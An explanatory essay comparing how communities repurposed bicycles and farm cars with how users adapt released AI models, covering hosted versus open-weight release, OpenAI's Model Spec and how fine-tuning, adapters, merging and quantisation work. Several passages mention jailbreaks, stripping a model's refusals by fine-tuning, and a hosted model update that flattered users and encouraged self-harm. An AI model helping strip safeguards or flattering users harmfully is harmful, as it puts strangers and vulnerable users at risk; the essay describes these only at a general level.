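# How user communities reinterpret and repurpose released AI models

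## Interpretive flexibility, closure and the release of a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text; recent ones also write software, search the web and carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build these models, decide what each should do and refuse to do, and release them. A model's intended behaviour is what its developer wants it to do, as trained into the model or stated in the developer's documents. After release, people who had no part in forming those wishes use the model, and their own wishes may differ. A novelist may want darker scenes than the developer allows, a hospital may want a model that never makes small talk, and a hobbyist with a good graphics card may want to examine the model's internals. These differences raise the question of who decides what a released model is for.

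Sociologists of technology have studied this kind of question for four decades, mostly with machines simpler than AI models. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) argued that the history of the bicycle looks like a steady series of improvements leading to the modern machine only in hindsight. In the 1880s, several very different bicycles were serious rivals. Lawson's Bicyclette, which histories of steady improvement count as a forerunner of the modern bicycle, failed commercially, while manufacturers sold some of the models that those histories treat as curiosities. Pinch and Bijker adopted a rule from the sociology of science that success and failure need the same kind of explanation. Saying that the safety bicycle won because it was better doesn't explain who judged it or by what test.

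### The high-wheeler and its riders

The Ordinary, or penny-farthing, was a high-wheeled bicycle with pedals on the axle of its large front wheel, so one turn of the pedals gave one turn of the wheel. Its speed was therefore the rate of pedalling times the radius of the wheel (v = ωr), and since riders could pedal only so fast, a faster bicycle needed a bigger wheel. The riders, "young men of means and nerve", wanted a bicycle for sport, and makers built it for them. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892, one of the last made, had a 56-inch wheel and covered nearly fifteen feet with each turn.

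Women and elderly men saw the same high-wheeler as a hazard. The rider sat almost over the centre of the wheel, so hitting a brick or a large stone could stop the wheel and throw the rider over the handlebar. Designers who tried to solve this problem lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back and gave the fork more slope. Their work led to the Xtraordinary of 1878 and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879. Pinch and Bijker treat the high-wheeler as two different machines, because people who saw it as a "macho machine" built ever larger wheels while those who saw it as an "unsafe machine" built smaller ones.

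Interpretive flexibility (Pinch and Bijker write "interpretative") is the condition in which different groups give the same artefact different meanings and use different tests to judge whether it works. The claim about tests is the stronger one. The sociologist Michael Mulkay had remarked that it is easy to show that the social meaning of television changes with its setting, but much harder to show that what counts as a working television changes too. Pinch and Bijker answer him with the example of the bicycle's front wheel. Making the wheel a few inches larger improved the bicycle by racers' tests but made it worse by the tests of anyone afraid of falling, and each judgement led designers in a different direction.

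A relevant social group is a set of people who share a meaning of an artefact, whether they are organised, like an army, or scattered individuals who have never met. Pinch and Bijker need the concept because, on their account, a difficulty with a machine becomes a problem only when it is a problem for some group. Members of a group need not use the artefact. Anti-cyclists jeered at riders, threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels, so the bicycle had a definite meaning for them. An obvious group, such as cyclists, may also need to be divided. Women count separately from other cyclists because custom kept them off the high-wheeler but allowed them tricycles. By 1890, makers had adapted enough bicycles for women that a reviewer at the annual Stanley cycle exhibition remarked on the number.

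Langdon Winner, a political theorist, objected in 1993 that this method focuses on the groups that take part in shaping a technology and overlooks people who are affected by the technology but have no voice. Including the stone-throwers, who neither made nor rode bicycles, answers part of the objection. But they could show their opposition by throwing stones, while a person whose face appears in the output of someone else's image model may not have even that means of protest.

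### How a dispute closes

Closure is the end of a dispute over what an artefact is for, when one meaning and one design become dominant. Users can reopen the dispute later, as American farmers did with the motor car. Closure is also a matter of degree. Pinch and Bijker gauge how settled a design is by how much a writer has to explain when naming it, though they concede that this also depends on the type of text, such as a research paper, a patent or a handbook. In 1879 the relevant groups saw an assortment of bicycles and tricycles rather than a "safety bicycle". By 1898 the term meant a bicycle with low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond frame and air tyres, and nobody needed to list these features. The invention is conventionally dated to 1884, but on this account it took nineteen years.

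Pinch and Bijker use the term rhetorical closure for cases where somebody declares a problem solved and the relevant groups accept the claim. Their example is an advertisement for the Facile, a somewhat lower bicycle with a 40- or 42-inch wheel. Its makers asked cyclists why they risked life and limb on high bicycles and promised "almost absolute safety". Engineers knew that the Facile's height and the forward position of its rider were still dangerous. This did not decide the matter, because closure depends on whether the relevant groups *see* the problem as solved. But Pinch and Bijker present the advertisement as an attempt at closure, and a different design eventually prevailed.

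In closure by redefinition of the problem, an artefact is accepted as the solution to a different problem from the one its makers meant to solve. The air tyre is an example. Dunlop and its other promoters offered it as a cure for vibration, which troubled riders of low-wheeled bicycles but not sporting cyclists on high wheels. Many engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity because it would be hard to keep inflated and seemed prone to slip on muddy roads, making an already unsteady machine worse. The public found it funny, and spectators laughed when a bicycle with air tyres first appeared at a racing track, but it beat every other bicycle there. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheel riders a considerable start, and before long all serious racers used air tyres for their speed.

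The tyre itself did not change, but sporting cyclists and the public accepted it once it had become a solution to the problem of going fast. Engineers came to accept it in a different way, which Pinch and Bijker do not discuss, and in 1896 makers were still selling sprung frames, a rival solution to vibration. Speed was not the natural test either. Pinch and Bijker point out that someone could have argued that speed is not what matters most in a bicycle, or that a race track is a poor guide to ordinary roads.

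According to a later paper on the framework, *The Social Construction of Technology*, closure occurs when no relevant group still has a problem with the artefact. The bicycle seems to have reached that point without the groups agreeing on what made the design good. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, names women, elderly men and racing cyclists as the groups that mattered most. Low wheels and air tyres removed the danger that women and elderly men had seen in the high-wheeler, and gave racing cyclists the speed they wanted.

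An AI developer that declares its model safe is roughly in the position of the Facile's makers, and a community that values a model for something nobody advertised resembles the racing cyclists. But Pinch and Bijker offered their scheme as a heuristic drawn from case studies, and one feature of the bicycle does not automatically carry over to AI. The maker's control over a bicycle ended when it was sold, whereas a model's developer chooses at release how much control to give up.

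### How a model is made and released

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it responds. They start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and has it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more likely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that developers have trouble removing it afterwards. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent manner and does not reliably refuse any request.

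A model's manner and refusals come from post-training, in which the developer trains the same weights further on far less material. This material consists of example conversations that show the desired conduct and judgements about which of several answers is better. Anthropic has written a long document, which it calls a constitution, describing the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses the document directly in training, both to produce synthetic data (examples that a model writes for the purpose) and to rank responses. A model's knowledge and its refusals therefore have largely separate origins. A model that declines to explain how to make an explosive may well still know the chemistry, which gives people who dislike the refusal a reason to try to get past it.

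The developer can then release the model in hosted or open-weight form. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, then publish the altered version as a fine-tune, a merge or some other derivative.

Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. People outside the company found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and when Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar fault had been found in that model,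 OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the old one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that taking a model down from the places that offer it makes it much harder to get, but nobody has a reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

They regard this as only partly a defect. DeepSeek R1, a model from a Chinese company, was close to the best systems of its day. Because its weights were openly released, researchers with no tie to the company could study its safety, and the company could not supervise them.

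### Where intended behaviour resides

Post-training puts intended behaviour into the weights, but developers can also express or enforce their intentions outside them. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a service places ahead of the user's messages. Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. A behaviour specification is a public document that describes how the developer wants the model to behave, while a use policy sets out what people may do with it. OpenAI states in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its specification describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

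The table shows how much of this stays with the developer after each kind of release.

| Where intended behaviour resides | After a hosted release | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer keeps them and can retrain, replace or withdraw the model | Anyone with a copy can alter it; the developer can publish a new version but cannot recall the old one |
| System prompt | The provider writes one for its own app; businesses that build on the model write theirs within its limits | Whoever runs the model writes it |
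| Input and output filters | The provider runs them | The developer can supply them; whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Behaviour specification | The developer writes it and can retrain the model to match a revision | The developer writes it; a revision does not change copies already downloaded |
| Use policy | The provider can monitor use and close accounts | The developer can state terms but has no central view of what people do |

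Some of these cells have exceptions in practice. A company unconnected with the developer may run an open-weight model as a hosted service, and that company then controls the filters and the accounts. Hosting does not give complete control either. Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, work on both kinds of model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the programming interface, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have used this access to draw harmful behaviour out of models whose weights they never held.

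Even so, the two columns differ in kind. After a hosted release, the layers back each other up. If post-training fails to prevent some behaviour, a filter may catch it, and if the filter fails, someone may notice and close the account. After an open-weight release, the person running the model can discard every layer except the weights, so whatever the developer most wants to preserve has to be built into the weights, which that person also controls.

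### A specification at work

OpenAI's Model Spec shows what a developer tries to settle and what it leaves to others. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and judged the new document philosophically and practically similar to the old one, so OpenAI's March account of how the Spec works remains a fair guide.

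The core of the Spec is a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from the outside programmers and firms who build products on its models (OpenAI calls these "developers"), and from users. OpenAI gives every instruction and every policy in the Spec a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one. At the top are hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override. They are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping a user make a bomb. Below them are defaults, which apply when nobody has stated a preference. Only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, but a hint is enough to change tone and style. A user who asks the model for a mocking roast should generally get one, despite the Spec's default against abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*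 (2026) describes the resulting division of labour: OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

In Pinch and Bijker's terms, OpenAI leaves the model's meaning open for most uses and seeks closure on a short list of prohibitions. In one example in the Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first demands an ethical justification. OpenAI reasons that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thinks good for society, it would become a judge of morality on a very broad scale. This is a real concession to users, but OpenAI still decides which matters go on the short list, and a user who disputes a hard rule cannot change it with any legitimate instruction.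 The sharpest disputes with users will probably be over these rules.

The Spec also supplies a test of whether the model works. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell a bug from a feature, which is true for people who accept the target. A refusal that matches the Spec is a feature by this test, but a screenwriter who needs a convincing poisoner will see it as a fault, and reading the Spec more closely won't change her mind. The same problem arises in Mulkay's harder case, the television.

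OpenAI aims the Spec at roughly zero to three months ahead of current behaviour, whereas the Facile's makers said that their product already performed as described. OpenAI gives several reasons why the models in use fall short. Training lags behind revisions of the text, sometimes teaches a contrary habit by accident, and can never cover every situation that users produce. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons its trainers did not intend, and then act differently in a new setting. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic likewise promises to be open about the ways in which Claude's behaviour departs from its intentions. It adds that it wrote the document for its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Intended behaviour can thus vary between models from the same company before anyone outside it has used or modified them.

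OpenAI also revises its Model Spec over time. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on 18 August that added guidance on teenagers and on how a model should treat false premises. Another version followed ten weeks later, in October. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules from that version so that style could follow users' preferences more closely. KIberblick takes the Spec to cover the GPT models in ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Because OpenAI hosts these models, a revision can reach every user through the next round of training, whereas a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b behaves the same way until its owner changes it.

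## How farmers reopened the design of the car

Owners were altering finished machines long before anyone could download a model. *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (Kline and Pinch, 1996) describes how farm people in the United States altered their cars. Pinch had co-written the study of the bicycle, but he and Ronald Kline, a historian of technology, now thought its idea of closure was too rigid. The bicycle study dealt mainly with the years when makers were still trying out designs, so it explained little about how users might reopen a settled design once they owned the machine. The car suited Kline and Pinch's purpose because its basic design settled early. By 1909 the standard car was large, with a front engine and rear-wheel drive, and city drivers saw it as a means of transport.

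### From devil wagon to farm engine

Many farm people at first wanted no cars. Cars frightened horses and killed chickens, and the drivers were mostly rich people from the city. Between 1902 and 1907 the press reported farmers stoning motorists, shooting at them and, on Long Island, hitting one with an iron pail. In 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars. These opponents saw the car as a "devil wagon", and Kline and Pinch argue that if the opponents had won, it would have become a short-distance vehicle for cities only. They lost, partly because makers had saturated the urban luxury market and began building cheaper cars that could cope with rutted roads. The most successful was the Ford Model T of late 1908. Influential farm papers also came to support the car. By 1920, 30 per cent of farm households owned one, against 24 per cent of other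 households.

Some farmers had meanwhile begun using the car as a stationary engine. In 1903 George Schmidt of Kansas advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker*, a farm paper, to raise the rear axle on blocks and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, a saw or a pump. Others used their cars to run hay balers, cider presses, butter churns and washing machines, and one rancher powered his sheep shears with a Cadillac. Afterwards the owner could take the car off its blocks and drive the family to church. In 1915 a farmer in Maine used a car for so many jobs that the tax assessors could not decide whether to class it as a pleasure vehicle or as agricultural machinery.

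Nearly all the people who repurposed cars this way were men. Many farm men had already run steam engines and threshers, and skill with machinery was part of what it meant to be a man on a farm. Kline and Pinch found only one woman who had done so, an independent farmer who pulled a hay rake with her car in 1918. More typically, a man jacked up the car and a woman worked the washing machine it powered. The practice also confirmed the men's standing as the farm's mechanics, so the group and the machine influenced each other.

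Nobody counted how many farmers took part. In interviews with 23 New York farm families, seven recalled that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, pickup truck or power source. Seven is a small number, and they were recalling events from decades earlier, but their accounts, together with letters and advertisements in farm papers, suggest that the practice was familiar. The practice may have been rarer on prosperous farms. A 1929 survey of 538 well-to-do Minnesota farms did not mention belt power from cars, and two-thirds of those farms had a separate stationary engine.

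In *Appropriating Technology*, Eglash distinguishes three degrees of change. In reinterpretation, people change only what a thing means. In adaptation, they also change its use, as Bedouin in Egypt did when they recorded their own songs on cassette players marketed for playback. In reinvention, they change its structure too, as low-rider mechanics did when they turned shock absorbers into devices for making the car bounce. Farmers adapted the car when they ran a belt from a jacked-up wheel, and reinvented it when they fitted it with a new axle and steel wheels for ploughing. Likewise, people adapt an AI model when they get unexpected work out of it by prompting, and reinvent it when they retrain its weights.

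### Forbid, tolerate, commercialise, replace

Kline and Pinch describe how producers responded to farmers' new uses of the car without classifying the responses, but four stand out. A producer can forbid a use, tolerate it, commercialise it by selling something that makes it easier, or replace it by offering a product that does the job better. Ford tried more than one of these, and changed its position depending on what it had to sell.

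In 1906 the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven car manufacturers about using a car as a stationary engine. Six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gearing that lets the two rear wheels turn at different speeds. Jacking up one wheel made it spin while the other stood still, which strained the gears. The warning was mechanically sound, but the manufacturers could not enforce it, and several technically competent farmers wrote to the paper to report good results. The editors still spent the next decade advising readers to buy stationary engines, which the paper regularly advertised. In 1919 they endorsed kits that took power from the car safely, which by then the paper also advertised.

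The seventh manufacturer, REO, was more accommodating. Its representative did not approve of using a car to power a sawmill, but thought farmers could save much labour if they harnessed the engine properly. Ford was even friendlier to the idea. A 1903 photograph shows Henry Ford sawing wood with a new car, and for years the company's magazines ran stories of farmers who did their chores with a Model T, which Ford advertised as "the universal car". In 1912 *Ford Times* reprinted a newspaper poem about a car that milked the cows and washed the clothes, and retitled it "Farming a la Ford". Ford tolerated these uses and got free publicity from the farmers' ingenuity, but left the equipment to others.

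Accessory firms were selling kits for taking power from a car by 1912, and advertisements for them multiplied in 1917, when the war had made farm labour and horses scarce. A company in St. Paul, Minnesota, sold a $35 kit that drew power from the crankshaft at the front of the car, so the farmer no longer had to jack up a wheel or strain the differential. This dealt with the main objection of 1906. Other kits, costing from $97.50 to $350, turned the whole car into a tractor, with large steel wheels, a heavy axle, a bigger radiator and gears that cut the speed to about three miles an hour. Kline and Pinch counted 22 companies that made them, while Bill Vossler, in the magazine *Farm Collector*, puts the number at about a dozen. The higher figure is probably better, since Kline and Pinch compiled it from advertisements in farm and motor papers. The best-known kit was the $195 Staude Mak-a-Tractor.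 *Ford Model T Runabout Converted to a Tractor, Reaping Grain, circa 1919*, a catalogue entry from The Henry Ford museum, estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 were made in all.

Some of the suppliers had started out as users. According to Penn Press's description of *Tinkering*, Franz's history of how Americans adapted their cars, some drivers first modified their own cars and later patented and sold accessories.

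Opponents of the kits sometimes tried to stop farmers from seeing them work. According to Vossler, the makers of the Smith Form-a-Tractor planned a demonstration at Fremont, Nebraska, in 1917, and a week beforehand a local commercial club sent tractors to plough up the site. After a court called this illegal, the club had part of the access road ploughed up and the rest closed "for repairs". Late in 1918 the American Tractor Association, a trade group, asked the government's War Industries Board to ban the manufacture of the kits. Kline and Pinch could not establish whether the Board agreed.

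Ford, too, turned against conversions as it developed its own truck and tractor. In 1916 it told its dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they converted Ford cars into trucks "and other makeshifts". The next year it began selling a one-ton truck and told dealers not to sell truck kits. Kit sales kept rising, and in 1918 Ford warned owners that altering their cars in this way would void the warranty. Kline and Pinch call this closure by contractual power, because one group used a contract to make another help settle what the car was for. This power was limited to the contract, so a dealer could escape it by leaving Ford for another manufacturer, and the independent kit makers had never needed Ford's permission.

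Kline and Pinch judge that purpose-built machines probably did more than any prohibition to curb farmers' use of cars as tractors and engines. Manufacturers brought out smaller, cheaper tractors, many of which could also drive other machinery by belt, and in 1915 Maytag began fitting washing machines with their own petrol engines. Footnote's *Turn Your Ford Car into a Tractor* (2026) adds a practical reason for the decline of tractor conversion kits. Farmers had to remove the attachment before driving to town, which took between fifteen minutes and two hours according to advertisements. Steel wheels tore up the road if left on.

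Tractors were slow to replace cars in farm work. During the Depression many families kept working with old cars because they could not afford a tractor, and the Pullford Company of Illinois was still advertising its conversion kit in 1940. Cheap federal loans then helped farmers buy tractors in large numbers. By the early 1950s, about half a century after Schmidt's letter, farm people had stopped ploughing fields and grinding grain with their cars, and Kline and Pinch date the second closure to this period.

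A replacement can also be a better version of the same product. Manufacturers had tried to sell women a separate electric car. When that failed, they gave the petrol car an electric starter and a closed body, which appealed to men as well.

Kline and Pinch conclude that manufacturers developed tractors and pickup trucks partly in response to what users had done with cars. "Partly" is an important qualification, because their evidence is largely timing and other causes fit the same dates. Armies wanted trucks during the First World War. The near-collapse of the petrol-tractor business in 1912 gave its makers enough reason to try smaller machines, and Ford's secretary told correspondents in 1908 that Ford was already designing a tractor. Farmers had shown since 1903 that they wanted cheap mechanical power, and companies with several reasons to supply it eventually did. Farmers mainly reopened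 the question of what a car was for, while the layout of the ordinary car stayed much as it was.

### Where cars and models part company

The analogy with AI models is weakest when it comes to copying. Every farmer who wanted a converted car needed a car and a kit, and Staude needed a factory to supply the kits. Someone who alters an open-weight model can publish the result once for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report over three million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b. At that rate, downloads would exceed Staude's entire output in under eight hours. These are downloads of the original model, and they don't equal users, but a popular derivative can spread the same way at almost no cost to its maker.

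This makes skill a different kind of barrier for AI models than it was for car kits. The kit makers tried to remove the need for skill. Promotional material for one kit, quoted in another *Farm Collector* article, promised that "any layman" could fit it in less than an hour. Still, each buyer had to do the job or find someone who could. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes four levels of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people at the bottom level can then run. The number of people able to modify a model therefore does not limit how many people use the modified version.

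Altering the largest models still takes expertise and a great deal of computing power. AI agents are starting to supply some of the expertise, but they still need the hardware. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test published in March, found that agents could further train a model for a narrow purpose but did not match the broad training that expert teams achieve. By October, *Athanor* (2026) had described a system in which an agent diagnoses the weaknesses of a raw pretrained model and runs a long series of training experiments to correct them.

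Users also risk less by altering a model than farmers did by repurposing a car. A farmer who jacked up the family car risked damaging its gears, and both the manufacturers' advice in 1906 and Ford's warranty threat in 1918 appealed to that risk. A person who fine-tunes a model can keep an untouched copy and start again if the result is poor, although Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless training data can weaken the altered model's safeguards. Developers therefore have a weaker appeal to the user's own interest than the carmakers had. They may still have a stronger case for forbidding some uses, because the danger reaches further. A humorous article of 1910 described a car that fell off its jack and careered across a back yard, dragging a washing machine and a servant behind it. Such a car endangered people nearby, whereas a model without refusals could help its user harm strangers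 anywhere.

Like an open-weight developer, Ford had limited knowledge of how people used its product. It heard about conversions from letters and dealers and could read the kit makers' advertisements, but it could not observe what farmers did with their cars. Tse and colleagues explain that a developer cannot observe what people do with downloaded weights either, and must rely on indirect signs such as published derivatives and patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models. A company that hosts its model can observe use directly, which no carmaker of the time could do.

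Ford could not take back the cars it had sold, just as the developer of an open-weight model cannot take back downloaded copies. But cars wear out and their owners have to buy something else, while a stored model does not wear out. A developer that wants to replace an old model therefore has to offer something its users prefer, and anyone who doesn't prefer it can keep using the old version.

Farm machinery has since moved closer to the hosted model. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the tractor maker Deere produces the only software tools that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment. The FTC and several states sued Deere in 2025 for supplying those tools only to authorised dealers. Under the settlement, Deere must offer farmers and independent repairers equivalent resources for ten years. The case concerned repairs, not recalls, but it shows that a manufacturer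 can keep some control over a machine after selling it. In this respect an open-weight model resembles a Model T more than a modern tractor does, because its owner can alter it and keep it running without the maker's help.

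## How derivative models are made and how they differ from their parents

People who modify an open-weight model start from its finished weights, which avoids the cost of pretraining. The starting model is called the parent, and the result is called a derivative. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide to documenting models on the site, describes four kinds of derivative that uploaders can use as labels.

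| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One parent and a set of chosen examples | A complete set of new weights, as large as the parent's | Yes |
| Adapter | One parent and a set of chosen examples | A small file that works only together with the parent | Yes, but of few weights |
| Merging | Two or more related models and the proportions in which to mix them | A complete set of new weights | No |
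| Quantisation | One model and a number of bits | The same model with rounded weights, in a smaller file | Usually none |

Makers can also apply the operations one after another, for example by fine-tuning a model, merging the result with another fine-tune and quantising the merged model.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model. The maker collects examples of the desired output, such as medical questions with good answers or chapters of horror fiction. As in pretraining, the software adjusts the weights to better predict the tokens in the examples. After many examples, it saves a complete new set of weights. If θ is the parent's weights and u is the sum of all the adjustments, the fine-tune's weights are θ + u.

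The software adjusts whatever weights help with the new examples. Nothing in the basic procedure preserves the parent's other behaviors, including its refusals. Training every weight also takes far more memory than running the model, because the software must store a running correction for each one.

An adapter reduces this cost. A model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. In the best-known method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the software leaves a matrix W as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A. The model then behaves as if its matrix were

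W' = W + BA

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. For an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the software trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the original count. The product BA is the same size as W and can change every entry in it. However, BA combines only 16 basic patterns, so it cannot produce every change that full fine-tuning could.

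The maker needs to publish only A and B, which work only with a copy of the parent. Users who have the parent can switch between adapters, such as one for legal drafting and one for role-play. They can also add BA to W permanently, which produces an ordinary, complete model that runs without a separate copy of the parent.

### Merging

Merging combines finished models number by number. The simplest recipe is a weighted average:

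W_merged = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

With α at 0.5, a weight of 0.20 in a storytelling model and the corresponding weight of 0.30 in a coding model combine to give 0.25. The maker hopes the result can both tell stories and write code. Combining the weights requires no training, so an ordinary computer with enough memory can do it.

The average makes sense only if a given position does the same job in both models. Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, small components that respond to features of the input, and their order is arbitrary. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled the hidden units of trained models, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, and the output stayed the same to within a ten-thousandth. Two models trained from separate random starts are therefore unlikely to end up with the same order. The seventh unit might respond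 to French in one and to dates in the other, and an average of the two would probably do neither job well.

Two fine-tunes of the same parent inherit its arrangement of units. If their weights are θ + u₁ and θ + u₂, an equal merge has the weights θ + ½u₁ + ½u₂, the parent plus half of each change. Plain averaging relies on this common ancestry, but researchers have developed ways to match the units of unrelated models before averaging them.

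### Quantisation

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB. At 4 bits per weight it takes up 4 GB. Only the 4-bit version fits on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, rounds a model's weights. In one of its simpler formats, the program divides the weights into blocks of 32, picks a scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a whole number from −8 to 7, the sixteen values that 4 bits can express. To use the model, it multiplies each whole number by its block's scale. If the scale is 0.05, a weight of 0.12 becomes 2.4 when divided by the scale, which the program rounds to 2 and later converts back to 0.10. An unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole block,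 so small blocks help by limiting the effect to the 31 other weights in its block.

The scales also take up space. Kurt puts one widely used 4-bit format at about 4.5 bits per weight, which would make the 8-billion-weight model about 4.5 GB. Under the usual approximation, each extra bit cuts the average squared rounding error to a quarter.

Kurt tested quantised versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. The smallest 3-bit version was 77 per cent smaller than the original, and its average score fell from 69.5 to 65.5. Its maths score dropped from 77.6 to 68.3, while its common-sense score hardly changed. A slightly larger 3-bit version, still 73 per cent smaller than the original, averaged 68.8. These tests are weak evidence about refusals, which a quantised model could lose or keep regardless of how well it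 does maths.

People who quantise a model usually want to preserve its behaviour, but quantisation still involves a disagreement over what counts as a working model, like the one over the bicycle's front wheel. A 3-bit version is worse by the developer's benchmarks, but it is the only version that works for someone whose computer cannot load the original.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped this activity in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, using records of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. The site has since grown, and Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) retrieved 2.94 million public records for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*.

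Laufer and his co-authors first gathered each model's metadata, a short structured text listing details such as its author, task, languages and licence, and often its parent. They then downloaded the model cards, the pages where makers describe their models. About two-thirds of the models had one. Wherever the metadata listed a parent, the researchers drew an arrow from the parent to the derivative, linking the models into family trees. A merge has several parents, so a family that contains merges is a network rather than a strict tree.

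IBM's Granite 3.1 headed one of the smaller trees, with 147 models including the original. Of the original's 18 direct children, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantised versions. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and one had many more descendants than the other. The tree spanned five generations.

Most families are wide and shallow. Across the site, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent-child pairs linked by fine-tuning, but only 40,922 grandparent-grandchild pairs and 10,965 pairs one generation further apart. They also counted nearly 120 million sibling pairs, meaning two fine-tunes of the same parent. This number is so large because each fine-tune forms a pair with every other fine-tune of its parent, so a parent with 500 fine-tunes has 124,750 sibling pairs. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025)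 reports a similar pattern among 109,211 models. Most had no more than two generations of fine-tuning, although the longest chain ran to 40.

### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues treated metadata as a rough equivalent of DNA and measured how much of it relatives shared. They listed the commonest words and word pairs in the metadata of the whole collection. For each model they counted how often each term appeared and gave more weight to terms that few other models used, so a shared tag for Icelandic counted for more than a shared tag for English. Each model thus became a list of numbers, v. The similarity of two models was the cosine of the angle between their lists:

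similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

The result is 1 when two models use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The researchers sampled pairs of related models only from the fine-tuning trees. They left out merges because these have several parents, and adapters and quantised versions because these seldom have descendants.

Models in the same family were much more alike than two models picked at random. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. The general pattern also held for two other measures of similarity and for the text of the model cards, though in one arrangement of four relatives, a parent and child were more alike than a pair of siblings.

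Random copying errors would make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. If a parent has ten traits and each child changes two at random, each child shares eight traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about six, because they have usually changed different ones. If all the children instead change the same two traits in the same way, each still shares eight with the parent, but the siblings share all ten. The finding that siblings resemble each other more than their parent therefore points to directed drift, in which makers who work separately tend to make the same changes.

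Laufer and colleagues found this drift in several traits. Models at the head of large families tend to list many languages, whereas their fine-tunes list one or a few, and the changes are overwhelmingly towards English. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". In 23 per cent of parent-child pairs, the models list different tasks, and 95 per cent of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks. Licences also change in a consistent direction.

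When thousands of people who have mostly never met keep making the same change, it probably has a shared cause. Laufer and colleagues suggest a strong market for English-language products and a wish to spend less effort on documentation. These makers may form what Pinch and Bijker call a relevant social group, and a shared direction of change in what people make is one way to detect such a group.

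The resemblance could also come from shared software rather than from users wanting the same things. Automatically generated wording appears only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that it comes from the training tools. Hugging Face notes that many software libraries add metadata when a user uploads a model. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the site affect what people report. Some of the resemblance may also come from the tagging system, because two fine-tunes of one model both carry a tag naming that parent, while the parent itself has no such tag.

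Comparing two models' metadata does not show how similarly they behave. A fine-tune that lists only English may still answer questions in Chinese as well as its parent does. A maker could also remove a model's refusals and leave almost every tag unchanged. The study is good evidence of how makers label and describe their models, but only indirect evidence of what the models do.

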